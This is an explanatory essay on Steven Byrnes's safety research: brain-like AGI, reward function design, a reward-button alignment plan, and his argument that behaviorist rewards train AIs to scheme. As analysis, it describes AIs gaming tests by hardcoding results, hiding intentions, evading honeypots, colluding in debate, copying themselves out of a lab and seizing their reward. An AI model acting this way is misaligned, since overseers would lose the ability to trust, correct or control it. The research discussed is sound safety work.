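# Steven Byrnes on reward function design and scheming AI

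## Before 2025: the brain as a learning agent with innate drives

Steven Byrnes is an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute and a physicist by training. Byrnes studies "brain-like AGI", a kind of AI that nobody has built yet, which would have broad human-level ability or more and use learning methods that resemble the brain's. Such a system would learn from reward, so its programmers would have to write a reward function, the code that scores what the agent does or experiences while it learns. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a book-length series of posts revised through 2026, Byrnes calls the choice of reward function an open problem and expects that the wrong one would produce an AGI that doesn't care whether people live or die.

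Byrnes's later arguments, about an AI trained to want a button pressed and about AIs that scheme, rest on a picture of the human brain worked out mostly before 2025. He starts with the brain because, on his account, humans also learn from reward and most of them still end up caring about other people, so at least one reward function with that result must exist.

### An agent that plans, acts and learns

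Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Byrnes thinks the brain runs a variant of actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. In this type, the agent has a world model, which predicts the consequences of actions and events. An "actor" uses the model to come up with plans, and a "critic", also called the value function, scores them.

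Byrnes gives the example of someone sitting downstairs and feeling cold. The idea of fetching a sweater comes up. The world model fills in what that would involve, and the value function gives the imagined plan a good score, so the plan stays in mind and starts to move the legs. If the score had been bad, the brain would have dropped the thought and produced another. The person then walks upstairs for half a minute, and nothing rewarding happens along the way. Innate circuits for warmth and touch deliver a reward only once the sweater is on, and the brain uses that reward to correct its value function.

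The reward function and the value function are easy to confuse, and much of what follows depends on the difference. The reward function comes from outside the learning process, written by a programmer or built by genes. The value function is a learned guess about how good a plan or situation is, and in the stairs example this guess alone keeps the person walking.

The textbook rule for correcting the guess is temporal-difference learning:

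V ← V + α(r + γV′ − V)

Here V is the current estimate, r is the reward just received, and V′ is the estimate for the next situation. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The expression in parentheses is the prediction error, the gap between what the agent expected and what it got. The learning rate α sets how much of that gap to close at each step.

Suppose an event always brings a reward of 1 and no further reward follows, so V′ = 0. Let α = 0.5 and start from V = 0. After the first occurrence, V is 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5. After the second, it is 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75, and after the third, 0.875. Each occurrence halves the remaining error. If the reward then stops coming, V falls to about 0.44, then 0.22, and on toward zero.

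In the simplest textbook setups, credit for a reward travels back only one time step per attempt. If brains learned this way in steps of 0.3 seconds, a person would need something like ten million vacations to learn to plan one a month ahead. Byrnes argues that brains avoid this problem because human thoughts extend over time. The thought "I'm getting lunch" is active on the bus to the restaurant and still active at the first bite, so a single lunch can be enough to attach value to that thought.

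Byrnes also thinks the brain's value function estimates something closer to the *next* reward that innate circuits will deliver than to the textbook's discounted sum of all future rewards. One reason is that a stubbed toe that hurts for 40 seconds doesn't seem twice as bad afterwards as one that hurts for 20. This is weak evidence, and Byrnes grants that the textbook version could give the same result with a more complicated reward function. The safety argument depends little on which version is right.

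### Two ways for the learning to go wrong

In *Reward Function Design*, a collection of working definitions from December 2025, Byrnes sorts the failures of such agents into two kinds. *Specification gaming*, also called reward hacking or outer misalignment, happens when the reward function rewards behavior the programmer did not want. For example, if the programmer rewards an AI for code that passes a set of tests, the AI can earn the reward by writing good code or by replacing the tests with a line that always reports success.

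*Goal misgeneralization*, or inner misalignment, is a fault in the value function. Training pulls the value function toward the reward function, but only in situations the agent has encountered. An agent that invents new plans will keep encountering new situations, where the two functions can diverge. The reward function can correct the value function after the agent carries out a plan, but that is too late if the plan was to copy itself out of the lab or rewrite its own reward function.

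Byrnes's clearest example is that many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. The drug would produce a high reward, but their value function, which guides the choice, assigns a low value to the plan of taking it. Because they never take the drug, they never get the reward that would change their minds. Some people go further. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, or an opioid addict naltrexone, which in effect changes the reward function to match the value function.

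Avoiding the drug is sensible from the agent's point of view, but Byrnes asks the reader to take the position of the programmer who wrote the reward function. The agent avoids what the function rewards and then tampers with the function, so the programmer can no longer tell from the code what the agent will try to do.

### Where human rewards come from

For a human, the reward function is the set of innate drives: pain is bad, eating when hungry is good, and so on. Byrnes places these in what the series calls the Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which takes up less than 10 percent of the brain's volume. *Two subsystems*, the third post of the series, compares its contents to the part of a company's tax software that lists which form to attach in which state. The genome holds a long list of similarly particular rules, such as getting goosebumps when cold, or feeling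 hungry when short of food and starting to reward the rest of the brain for finding some.

The rest of the brain is the Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Byrnes holds that it "learns from scratch". At the start of life its outputs are no more useful to the animal than random ones, like those of an artificial neural network with random weights, and they become useful only through learning. This claim is weaker than the old idea of a blank slate, because the learning rules and the large-scale wiring are innate and only the content has to be learned.

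This split makes it hard for evolution to build in innate reactions. A mouse should run when a dark blob expands overhead, because the blob is often a bird. The mouse's visual cortex may well learn to detect such blobs, but which neurons do so depends on the animal's experience, so genes can't wire an escape reflex to them in advance. The Steering Subsystem therefore needs its own crude detectors. Byrnes thinks this is why mammals process vision both in the cortex and in a brainstem structure called the superior colliculus.

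Byrnes offers several lines of evidence for learning from scratch in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*. Some developmental researchers argue that the cortex has no control over a newborn's movements, which fits the hypothesis. But experiments on newborns are hard to interpret, and scientists have argued for decades over whether babies really imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue. Another argument concerns the cerebellum, where some 50 billion granule cells mix incoming signals. A genome of under a gigabyte could hardly specify each connection, so the mixing is probably random at a fine scale, and whatever receives the output has to learn what it means. Byrnes is most persuaded by having spent years explaining facts about the mind under this assumption and finding that it went well. That is a fair reason for Byrnes to keep going, but it should persuade other people less, since a theorist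 can have the same experience with a wrong theory.

Neuroscientists and psychologists disagree about the hypothesis, and Byrnes says few of them have framed the question in these terms. He counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly as a likely supporter. The likely opponents include the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum and evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who think evolution equipped the mind with specialized modules. This classification is Byrnes's own, and much of it is a guess about what people would say. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in Asterisk, calls Byrnes's account "a remarkable synthesis of the neuroscience literature". Its writer was already close to this view, having proposed in 2016 that evolved training signals shape the cortex.

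Byrnes also makes a claim that matters more for AI, that friendship and the sense of justice come, directly or indirectly, from the same hardwired source as hunger. *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, from January 2026, contains several arguments for this. One is that if programmers set the reward of MuZero, a game-playing AI, to zero at all times, it would produce random moves forever and never start to pursue justice. Another is that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that orchestrate parenting and sociability, just as they have for aggression. The MuZero argument shows that motivation needs some reward, but not that the reward is social, because a child could in principle learn to value friends as a route to food and safety. The rodent cells are better evidence for dedicated social drives, though Byrnes is extrapolating from rodents to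 humans.

If Byrnes is right, intelligence alone does not make an agent kind. High-functioning sociopaths seem to lack some of the usual social drives, yet they can still understand the world well. The programmers of a brain-like AGI would have to build in such drives deliberately, so they would need to know how the drives work.

### How a hardwired drive could respond to a thought

Social drives pose a difficulty because they respond to things no crude detector can pick up. For example, a person feels good when they learn from one friend that another friend thinks well of them. The cortex represents that news as a pattern of activity among learned, unlabeled concepts, which the hypothalamus has no built-in way to interpret. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem. He had been stuck on it since 2019 and proposed an answer in 2024 in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*.

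In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes works through a simpler case, comparing a big spider in plain view with a big spider that you know is nearby but can't see. Both are dangerous. The genome can supply a rough visual detector for the spider in view, which can trigger a negative reward. No detector can pick up the hidden spider, so the brain has to rely on the many concepts that the two situations share.

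Because the value function generalizes, it would handle this by itself for a while. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sight of a spider brings a reward of −1, and that the value function initially assigns the hidden spider −0.8 because it resembles a visible one. Each time the person thinks of the hidden spider and no punishment arrives, the update rule applies with r = 0. With α = 0.5 and V′ = 0, the value moves to −0.4, then −0.2, then −0.1, and the person learns that closing one's eyes solves the problem. (These numbers leave out the possibility that the hidden spider later walks into view, which would push the value back down.)

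So the generalization has to happen in a step that feeds into the reward, which Byrnes calls upstream generalization. In the 2024 proposal, a separate learned circuit, a "short-term predictor", takes cortex activity as input and learns which thoughts tend to come just before the brainstem's spider reaction. Its output can then trigger the reaction when no spider is visible. If thinking of the hidden spider now produces a real reward of −0.8, the prediction error is zero and the value doesn't change.

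The same problem arises for the predictor, because it is a learning circuit too. It should unlearn its response to the hidden spider when the visual detector stays silent. Byrnes's answer is that the brain turns its learning rate up and down. The predictor learns while attention is on what the eyes are taking in, but during memory or imagination it produces output without updating. This also helps keep it from learning nonsense. If a spider appears while someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift, a reflex first shifts their attention to the spider, and the predictor learns only after that, so the fear attaches to spiders and not to the singer.

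Byrnes explains the response to people in the same way. The brainstem has crude detectors for human faces, voices, gait and touch. When one fires, it switches on a signal that Byrnes calls "thinking of a conspecific" (a member of one's own species). A predictor learns which thoughts go with that signal, and from then on the thought of a person alone can switch it on. Byrnes stated the learning rule most plainly in a 2025 post excerpted in *Reward Function Design*. The predictor updates only when the senses pick up an actual person. The rest of the time, it still responds to thoughts but does not learn from them. A friend who has moved abroad therefore still counts as a person to the drives, and most people do not gradually learn that it's fine to cheat friends who aren't in the room.

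For the brain to care about other people as well as detect them, the Steering Subsystem needs some indication of what they feel. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* proposes a more speculative mechanism for this. While a person attends to their own body, another predictor learns to translate the brain's concept of stress into a signal the brainstem can use. When that person later looks at their boss, Zoe, the "conspecific" signal cuts attention to their own body for a fraction of a second, so any concept of stress active at that moment is about Zoe. The predictor still fires, which gives the brainstem a usable reading of how Zoe seems to feel. Byrnes uses this reading to explain two social drives, which later posts call Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. Both depend on what the person is thinking as well as on what they do, a property he treats as decisive in his 2025 argument about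 scheming.

Very little of this has direct experimental support, and the third version of the preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), still has "a sketch" in its title. Byrnes is confident about the detectors and the predictors, fairly comfortable with the mechanism for reading feelings, and calls the particular drives "much more new and speculative". Animal studies offer limited help. Rats will free a trapped rat only if they feel friendly toward it, but Byrnes concedes that something simpler could explain this, such as an innate liking for the squeak of a happy rat. Byrnes also doesn't know where the "conspecific" signal is located, but guesses that it is in a cell group in the medial preoptic part of the hypothalamus. To test this, Byrnes suggests finding the brainstem's face detector, tracing its outputs, and studying each target. A full wiring diagram of a mouse brain,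 which Byrnes thinks feasible within years, would speed up that search.

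## Spring 2025: an AI trained to want a button pressed

David Silver led the work on the game-playing systems AlphaGo and MuZero, and Richard Sutton wrote the 1988 paper on temporal-difference learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that AI will become superhuman by learning mostly from its own experience and less from human text and ratings. Byrnes agrees with that forecast, but in his reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he argues that the reward functions Silver and Sutton suggest would produce an AI that acts cooperative only while that serves its own ends. The dispute has practical stakes because Silver has left DeepMind to found a company on this idea. The blog post *Era of Experience* (2026) puts the company's reported seed funding at around a billion dollars.

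### Rewards taken from the world

Silver and Sutton think human ratings limit what an AI can achieve, because raters can't reward a good idea they fail to appreciate. They want the reward to come from measurable consequences. It could depend on heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken for a user who asks to get fitter, or on exam results for someone learning Spanish. A neural network would pick and combine such measurements to suit the user's goal, and the user's feedback would adjust the network over time. Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimization, in which the upper level tunes the reward function to please the user and the lower level trains the agent on the resulting reward function.

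Byrnes answers with examples of specification gaming. The fitness agent could earn more reward by threatening to kill the user if they don't exercise, or by attaching the step tracker to a paint shaker. An agent with five years to teach someone Spanish could send out copies of itself to earn or steal money, then use it to hire tutors or bribe whoever runs the exam. If the reward includes the user's feedback, the agent can extort that feedback.

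Silver and Sutton discuss a case of this kind, in which an AI turns the whole Earth into paperclips. They expect signs of human concern to change the reward function before that happens, but say there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". Byrnes replies that choosing flexibly among reward functions doesn't help if they are all dangerous, and calls the range of options "a 100-dimensional snake pit". He gives examples and challenges people to write down a reward function he can't break, but he hasn't proved that every option is dangerous. Even if some are safe, Silver and Sutton's answer assumes that people will still be able to change the reward function, and an agent that wants paperclips has a reason to stop them.

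### The usual agent debugging loop

Byrnes credits reinforcement learning's success despite these unsolved problems to what he calls "the usual agent debugging loop". Programmers train an agent and watch what it does. If they don't like the result, they turn it off, change the reward function or the training environment, and try again. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, for example, an AI racked up points by spinning in circles while on fire. Programmers could respond by adding rewards for passing waypoints along the course.

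Byrnes expects the loop to keep working for a good while and make companies a lot of money, until an agent plans well enough to see the programmers' corrections as another obstacle. Just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch, an agent that expects correction can hide its intentions while it gathers resources and copies itself elsewhere, so the programmers see nothing to fix. Less capable agents might try to deceive people and get caught, but Byrnes fears that programmers would train away the visible signs and think they had solved the problem.

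Even on visible faults, the loop has done worse than Byrnes expected. In the comments under his reply, he guessed that AI companies would correct the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model "in the very near future" without new ideas. A year later Alex Mallen still reported, in Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, that current AIs routinely hardcode test cases and downplay problems in their work. (Redwood Research is an AI safety group.)

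A commenter suggested that companies may have to solve specification gaming before they can build extremely capable AI. Byrnes doubts this because he sees an easy short-term workaround. A person could hold a button that delivers the reward and press it only when sure that the AI's work was good.

### Setting up the button

Later that spring, Byrnes worked out this idea in *Reward button alignment*. He calls the idea a terrible plan, but analyzes it because he expects people to try it and because it might serve as one stage of a better plan.

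The programmers first let the AGI learn about the world in a closed environment, from material such as YouTube videos. They then make its other sources of reward, such as curiosity, much weaker than the button, or turn them off and reset the value function to zero. Byrnes thinks this need not ruin the AGI's abilities. Next, someone presses the button a few times while the AGI watches on a video feed. Telling the AGI about the button isn't enough, just as people get addicted to drugs by taking them, not by hearing about them. After that, the programmers can offer a press in return for a task. They have to build a record of keeping their promises, or the AGI won't trust them.

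Byrnes usually considers inner alignment hard, but calls this case "easy mode". A button press is a conspicuous event that comes right before every reward, so the learning process can easily attach value to it. An abstract aim like being helpful offers no such event. The agent also keeps learning, so if it starts to like red buttons in general, it will find the others disappointing and lose interest in them. To make the case easier still, Byrnes assumes security good enough that the agent can't seize the button or manipulate anyone into pressing it.

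A few presses should be enough, just as one good lunch is enough for a person. AlphaZero, another of Silver's game-playing systems, did need millions of rewards to get very good at Go.

This agent wants someone to press the button, which is different from wanting reward. Similarly, a hungry person wants food, even though eating also brings a reward. The agent could also get its reward by breaking open the wall and shorting the wire behind the button. But it may rate that plan as bad because shorting the wire would wreck what it cares about, much as a person might refuse to try an addictive drug. Byrnes thinks the agent probably won't want reward for its own sake, though he can't rule it out.

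### A billion dollars and a year of checks

Suppose the owner gives the agent a bank account containing $100,000 and promises to press the button after withdrawing $1 billion from it. The owner will wait a year after the withdrawal before pressing the button, and will look for lawbreaking or any other "funny business" during that time. The owner alone decides what counts as funny business, so the agent has good reason to ask before trying anything doubtful.

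The delay shouldn't matter much, because the agent already values the press and can work out which plans lead to one. The owner doesn't need any talent for supervising AI, because competent lawyers and accountants can do the checks, and a year gives the police and the public time to notice any harm. Byrnes thinks people could automate the economy this way and make trillions of dollars, "until catastrophic AGI takeover, of course".

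Byrnes admits that an AI able to make a billion dollars on its own could probably also brainwash its owner or steal the button, and says the reader can substitute a smaller job, such as making a successful app. This is a large concession, because the plan is useful only while the agent is clever enough to do valuable work but not clever enough to get the button some other way, and nobody knows how long that period would last.

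Byrnes finds it hard to predict what the agent would do once it could take control. It might force people to press the button repeatedly, drug them so that they want to, build a robot to press it, or add more buttons. This uncertainty is a case of goal misgeneralization. In every version, though, people who keep their power could destroy the button, so the agent has a reason to disempower or kill them.

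Byrnes also worries that training a brain-like AGI to want button presses could be immoral, because he expects such an AGI to have a good claim to consciousness. It would be cruel to get a person addicted to a drug and then ration it in return for obedience. He is less sure that the comparison holds for an AGI, because programmers might be able to build it to enjoy the presses without suffering much between them.

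### Asking the agent to solve alignment

The plan would look better if it only had to work for a while. The owner could ask the agent for a better way to align AGI and promise to press the button if the answer is good.

Byrnes sees two ways this could fail. The agent might decide that seizing the button is easier than solving alignment, or it might produce a plan that convinces the owner but doesn't work. A bank can confirm that a billion dollars has arrived, but there is no comparable service for checking alignment plans. Specialists such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano have disagreed for years about what a good plan looks like, and outsiders struggle to tell who is right. One commenter objected that in many fields, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. That is often true, but the specialists' long disagreement is decent evidence that alignment is an exception, at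 least for now.

Debate might help with the checking. One copy of the agent proposes a plan, a second copy attacks it, and the owner presses the button for whichever is more convincing. Byrnes finds debate more interesting in this setting than he used to. He still expects it to fail, because both copies would gain more from controlling the buttons than from winning the debate, so they would try to cooperate against the owner.

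### Securing or hiding the button

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a more secure reward in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Byrnes quotes at length. Bostrom imagined an AI that values "cryptographic reward tokens", secret number sequences generated before the AI existed. The AI could not forge the tokens, and its operators would destroy them if it tried to seize them. The first token would give the AI 99 percent of the utility it could ever have, the second would give it 99 percent of what remained, and so on.

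This leaves the AI little to gain from rebelling. Suppose the maximum utility is 1, cooperating carries a 1 percent risk of losing the next token, and rebelling carries a 2 percent risk of losing all of them. Cooperating is then worth at least 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 from the first token alone. Rebelling is worth at most 0.98 × 1 = 0.98, even if success brings every token.

Bostrom saw that the AI might not trust its operators to deliver its reward, and that the operators might not be able to tell whether its work was good for them. Byrnes adds that nobody knows how to give an AI a utility function of a chosen shape. Programmers could train an agent to want tokens the same way they would train it to want button presses, but its desire for tokens would then lack the steeply diminishing returns that the arithmetic depends on. He considers tokens only slightly better than a button on a wall, even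 if several people have to approve each one.

The programmers could also hide the button. After the agent sends an email, they sometimes pause the agent, read and score the email, and restart the agent with the reward already arriving. The agent never sees a button press or a disapproving face, so sending a good email feels satisfying, like swallowing food when hungry. Byrnes still expects this agent to try to get a copy of itself onto the internet and gain power, because it would learn to value seeming to do well. He made this argument in full that July.

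### Doubts about what the agent would want

One commenter doubted that the agent would keep wanting the button pressed. Human addicts often want to stop wanting the drug, or want a better drug, so a more intelligent button addict might try to remove the desire or stretch it into something strange. Byrnes answers that addicts want to quit because the drug competes with their other drives, and the setup has removed the agent's other drives. He compares the result to clinical depression, in which everything a person used to like loses its appeal, except that the button keeps its appeal for the agent. The agent might still seek a better drug by building its own button and wiring it to its reward channel. Byrnes would rely on cybersecurity to prevent that, and accepts that this won't stop a superintelligence.

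Another commenter asked whether a reflective agent would endorse only button presses, or also the things it had learned to value as steps toward them, such as knowledge and resources. Byrnes's point about disappointing buttons only partly answers the question. Continued learning can remove a mistaken desire as long as the agent keeps acting on that desire and can't block the correction.

A better-known objection is that agents don't come to want reward in the first place. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued this in 2022 in *Reward is not the optimization target*. Suppose a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts trash in the can. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the action, which were about trash. When the robot later works out what the button does, it has no reason to press the button and some reason not to, since a robot hooked on the button would stop putting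 trash away.

Byrnes thinks he and Turner are both right. Turner denies that every agent will inevitably want the button, while Byrnes gives instructions for producing one that does. Turner's advice fits this reading. He says to keep the button away from an AI until it can foresee the effects of pressing it, and Byrnes's programmers deliberately do the opposite. The two also have different algorithms in mind. Turner later added a note limiting his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behavior directly without a learned model of the world.

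Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning produces agents that aim at reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted to researchers, cites the writer Gwern's view that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do aim at reward. Turner grants that some textbook methods would eventually send an agent across the world to take a rewarding drug, but only under conditions, such as exhaustive exploration, that no real agent could survive. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models have already learned what reward is before their reinforcement learning begins.

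### Keeping the agent satisfied

Another commenter suggested that training AIs to seek reward might make them safer for a time, because an AI that cares only about its score on the current task has less reason to scheme for a distant goal. Mallen developed a related idea in March 2026, in Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*. He proposes that when an AI wants something developers can easily provide, such as a high score, they give it nearly all of what it wants as long as they don't catch it undermining them, plus a small bonus for good work.

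This reverses the incentive in the button plan, where the agent works because it is hungry. Mallen points out that a hungry dog obeys its trainer only when obedience looks like the best way to get food. If the trainer can't see the dog, or someone has spilled a bag of treats, hunger makes the dog less helpful. An AI doing alignment research is like the unwatched dog, since people can't easily check its work.

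Mallen's arithmetic is close to Bostrom's, but Mallen would measure an AI's existing preferences instead of installing new ones. Suppose guaranteed payment is worth as much to the AI as a 99 percent chance of the cheap thing it wants most. If it is 90 percent sure that developers will pay, it should rebel only when its chance of success exceeds about 0.99 × 0.90, or 89 percent. This holds only if all its unintended wants are cheap to satisfy. If some are ambitious, satisfying the rest could free it to pursue those. Developers also have to find out what the AI wants. When Mallen tried a version of his procedure on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having preferences of its own.

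Satiation fits Byrnes's agent poorly because Mallen's most promising case is an AI whose interest ends with the current task, while the button agent will work for years toward a press and may always want another. Mallen doesn't expect satiation to work indefinitely even for short-sighted AIs, because taking control would be a sufficiently powerful AI's most reliable way to secure even something easy to provide. In debate, Redwood Research expects one reward-seeker to inform on another if that raises its own score, whereas Byrnes's debaters plan far enough ahead to gain from a joint escape.

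## July 2025: why rewards for behavior alone would lead to scheming

Hiding the reward button keeps an agent from getting attached to it, but the reward still depends on what the overseers can observe. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes argues that this dependence is enough to produce an AI that schemes, meaning it pretends to cooperate while looking for chances to escape control or do serious harm. The post shortens a dialogue from February 2025, in which Byrnes argued both sides because he didn't know which was right.

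### Same behavior, different motives

Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's visible actions and the state of the world. The name comes from a school of psychology that studied outward behavior and set aside thoughts and feelings. A game score is a behaviorist reward, and so is the reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which AI companies use to make language models more helpful and polite. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, and a second model, called the "reward model", learns to predict the ratings from the text of the answers. The number it predicts for an answer becomes the reward.

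A non-behaviorist reward also depends on what happens inside the agent. One of the few examples in textbooks is a curiosity reward, which an agent gets for encountering something new to it. Byrnes thinks human social drives are also non-behaviorist. A reward isn't safe just because it is non-behaviorist, and he thinks curiosity makes alignment harder.

A behaviorist reward can't distinguish between two agents that do the same thing for different reasons. Suppose an AI earns a reward for making a true statement that it believes. Sooner or later it will make such a statement when it is only 95 percent sure, then when it is 90 percent sure, and get the same reward each time. Training pushes its value function toward making such statements, but doesn't shape its reasons for making them.

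### From punishing lies to punishing getting caught

Overseers who want an honest AI can give it a negative reward for lying only when they detect the lie, so in practice they are punishing it for getting caught. Byrnes argues that the AI will therefore come to want to avoid getting caught, rather than to avoid lying.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an agent breaks the rules 100 times. The overseers catch 90 of these acts and give each a reward of −1. They miss the other 10, which get +1 because the agent seems to have done good work. If the agent has a single concept, "breaking rules", its best prediction is the average reward, −0.8. That prediction is off by 0.2 in 90 cases and by 1.8 in 10, so the mean squared error is 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 3.24 = 0.36. An agent with two concepts, "caught" and "not caught", can predict −1 for the first and +1 for the second with no error, so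 it now likes breaking rules when it isn't caught.

The split helps only if the agent can tell the two kinds of case apart before it acts, but even a partial ability to do so is useful. If it can pick out 20 acts that include the 10 the overseers will miss, it should value those 20 at 0 and the other 80 at −1, which lowers the error to 0.20. If it can narrow the 20 down to 12, still including those 10, their average reward is (10 − 2)/12, or about +0.67, and breaking the rules in those cases looks attractive. The agent doesn't have to think about detection explicitly, because it could simply dislike the kinds of cheating that are easy to see.

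An honest agent might refuse to try cheating, much as people refuse to try addictive drugs. Byrnes doubts that refusing would protect the agent, because it can learn to follow rules only by sometimes breaking them. The first violations are also minor, such as flattering the overseers or leaving out something barely worth mentioning, and the overseers will reward some of them from the start of training.

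Byrnes expects the liking for undetected violations to generalize. In his usual example, an AI in a lab would love to send a secret copy of itself onto the internet, where the copy would gather money and power by any means necessary. The copy would help with almost any goal. If the AI wants to win video games, the copy can buy computing power and hack back into the lab to improve the AI. If it wants to write a great scientific paper, the copy can run experiments and hire ghostwriters. If it wants reward itself, the copy can blackmail the staff into setting the reward to its maximum.

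Byrnes admits that this argument isn't conclusive, since reinforcement learning rarely finds the best strategy and a given AI might never arrive at this one. He returned to the point a year later in *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)* (2026), arguing that an AI that optimizes imperfectly, or wants a mixture of things, is still dangerous if it doesn't care about people. For example, an AI that wants paperclips, staples and other office supplies is no safer than one that wants only paperclips.

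The July 2025 claim is about what the AI wants, and leaves open whether it ever gets a chance to act on those wants. An AI that behaves well forever because it never finds a safe opportunity still counts as scheming. Byrnes compares it to a child who enjoys climbing play structures and says he would like to go to outer space. Keeping the child away from rockets is easy, but keeping him from wanting to go would require stopping him from ever enjoying being up high. Limiting the claim to wants makes it easier to defend, but also means the argument gives no estimate of how likely a takeover is.

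### Honeypots, simple rules and cautious rewards

Overseers could set honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave, and punish the AI whenever it takes one. They might hope that it eventually stops wanting to escape. Byrnes compares the AI to a prisoner whom guards have caught and harshly punished for several escape attempts. If a riot left the guards dead and the front door open, and a bus outside was about to leave for a country that wouldn't send him back, anyone would still expect the prisoner to escape.

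The prisoner example, which Byrnes added to the post in December 2025, proves less than it seems to. The prisoner wanted freedom before any guard punished him, and ordinary human drives sustain that desire. An AI early in training may have no desire to escape, and the example doesn't explain why it would acquire one.

Byrnes's comparison with scones is closer to how the learning would work. A person who likes good scones and buys a lousy one doesn't stop liking good scones, but gets better at judging them before buying. An AI that falls for a honeypot would likewise learn that this act was the kind that gets caught, and would get better at spotting honeypots. The comparison assumes that the AI has already been rewarded for violations that nobody noticed, since someone who had eaten only lousy scones would probably give up on them. Byrnes still wants programmers to use honeypots, but to check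 an AI's motives, not as the main way to shape them.

Byrnes also rejects the argument that training might favor "follow the rules" because it is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice". He replies that simplicity can break a tie when there is no evidence, but here the AI has seen for itself that sneaky violations lead to reward. MuZero can learn that touching a ghost in Pac-Man is bad except when the ghost turns blue, so a more capable agent can surely learn an exception for violations it can get away with.

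Programmers could also train a reward model on many labeled examples of good and bad behavior. Byrnes expects that an AI that can fool people would also fool a model trained on their labels, and such models are known to produce strange outputs on unfamiliar inputs. Programmers could penalize anything unfamiliar, but that would also penalize new ideas.

A commenter suggested a more flexible penalty: the reward model would estimate its own uncertainty and subtract, for example, five standard deviations from the estimated reward. A plan with an estimated reward of 10 and a standard deviation of 3 would then score 10 − 15 = −5. If a cautious experiment reduced the standard deviation to 1, the score would rise to 5, so the agent would have a reason to investigate before acting. This could discourage bizarre plans, but it would do less about a well-hidden lie, which looks like an ordinary good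 answer and so would have low estimated uncertainty.

Byrnes also considers keeping the AI too ignorant of its situation to scheme. He agrees that this would work, but doubts that such an AI could do much to protect the world from more capable AIs. He is also not reassured that companies are fixing current models' tendency to lie, because the usual debugging loop removes only the faults that programmers notice.

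### The exchange with Rohin Shah

If an AI cared only about its current task, it would gain nothing from a secret copy whose efforts produce results next year. One method meant to create such an AI is MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval). An overseer rewards each step according to how promising it looks, and later results don't change the reward for earlier steps. Byrnes rejects MONA mainly because he thinks it would make the AI too weak. He also worries that the AI could acquire long-term desires by accident.

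Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in the comments on *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* that ordinary reinforcement learning has a similar limit, because each reward depends on what the agent did over some bounded time. Training should therefore encourage secret power-seeking only if it pays off within that time, which is currently short.

Byrnes answered that T doesn't limit how far ahead a brain-like agent plans, and gave the example of his ten-year-old son, who is pursuing a 30-year career plan. His answer depends on the agent judging imagined futures with a value function, and he set current language models aside. Another commenter expected T itself to grow to a year or even ten, because many of the most valuable jobs require long memory.

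Shah and Byrnes also disagreed about oversight. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had written in 2022 that he was most optimistic about reward functions that get smarter in parallel with the agent. Byrnes took this to mean using AI assistants to catch misbehavior. He first replied that the assistants would make mistakes and would be scheming too. Shah responded that the assistants only have to be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them. He added that a human who isn't scheming could oversee the first assistant, which would then help oversee the next. Shah also complained that Byrnes treated the hostile AI as flawless and the helpful ones as full of weaknesses.

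Byrnes agreed that the point about starting from a human was a valid answer to what he had written, and he rewrote the passage twice. He still doubts the plan for other reasons. He had also described a smooth slope from flattery to manipulation to mind control. He now grants that good assistants might keep an AI from sliding far down it, and he notes in the post's changelog that the slope is not a decisive argument. He moved the worry about accidental long-term desires to a footnote after Shah said it supported "this might happen" and not "this is doomed". Another reader, Jeremy Gillen, got him to correct a sentence implying that an AI unable to form complicated preferences couldn't be dangerous.

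Byrnes kept his central claim that even occasional missed violations teach an AI to want not to get caught. The invented numbers give both Byrnes and Shah some support. If overseers catch 99 acts out of 100, the error from using a single concept falls from 0.36 to about 0.04, so training pushes much less strongly toward splitting the concept. But an agent that can recognize in advance the act they will miss still predicts its rewards better by treating it separately. A lot depends on whether the overseers' mistakes follow a pattern that the agent can learn. Shah's standard, that the agent can't systematically exploit its overseers, nearly requires that the mistakes have no such pattern.

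### Whether the argument applies to language models

Byrnes extends the argument to future language models only if their competence comes overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning. Today's models get most of their competence from pretraining, in which they learn to predict mostly human-written text.

RLHF makes a model, if anything, slightly less capable. Byrnes expects a weak learning algorithm with a flawed reward to produce harmless nonsense, such as repeating the word "bean", and companies prevent even that by limiting how much RLHF changes the model. The same limit would keep a brain-like AGI from learning anything impressive. RLHF also resembles MONA, which discourages long-term schemes.

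Byrnes is more worried about RLVR, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which an automatic checker tests whether code runs or an answer is right. Models trained this way have often lied and cheated. He thinks models pick up some niceness from human text and that RLVR gradually dilutes it, so a lot more RLVR could lead to scheming.

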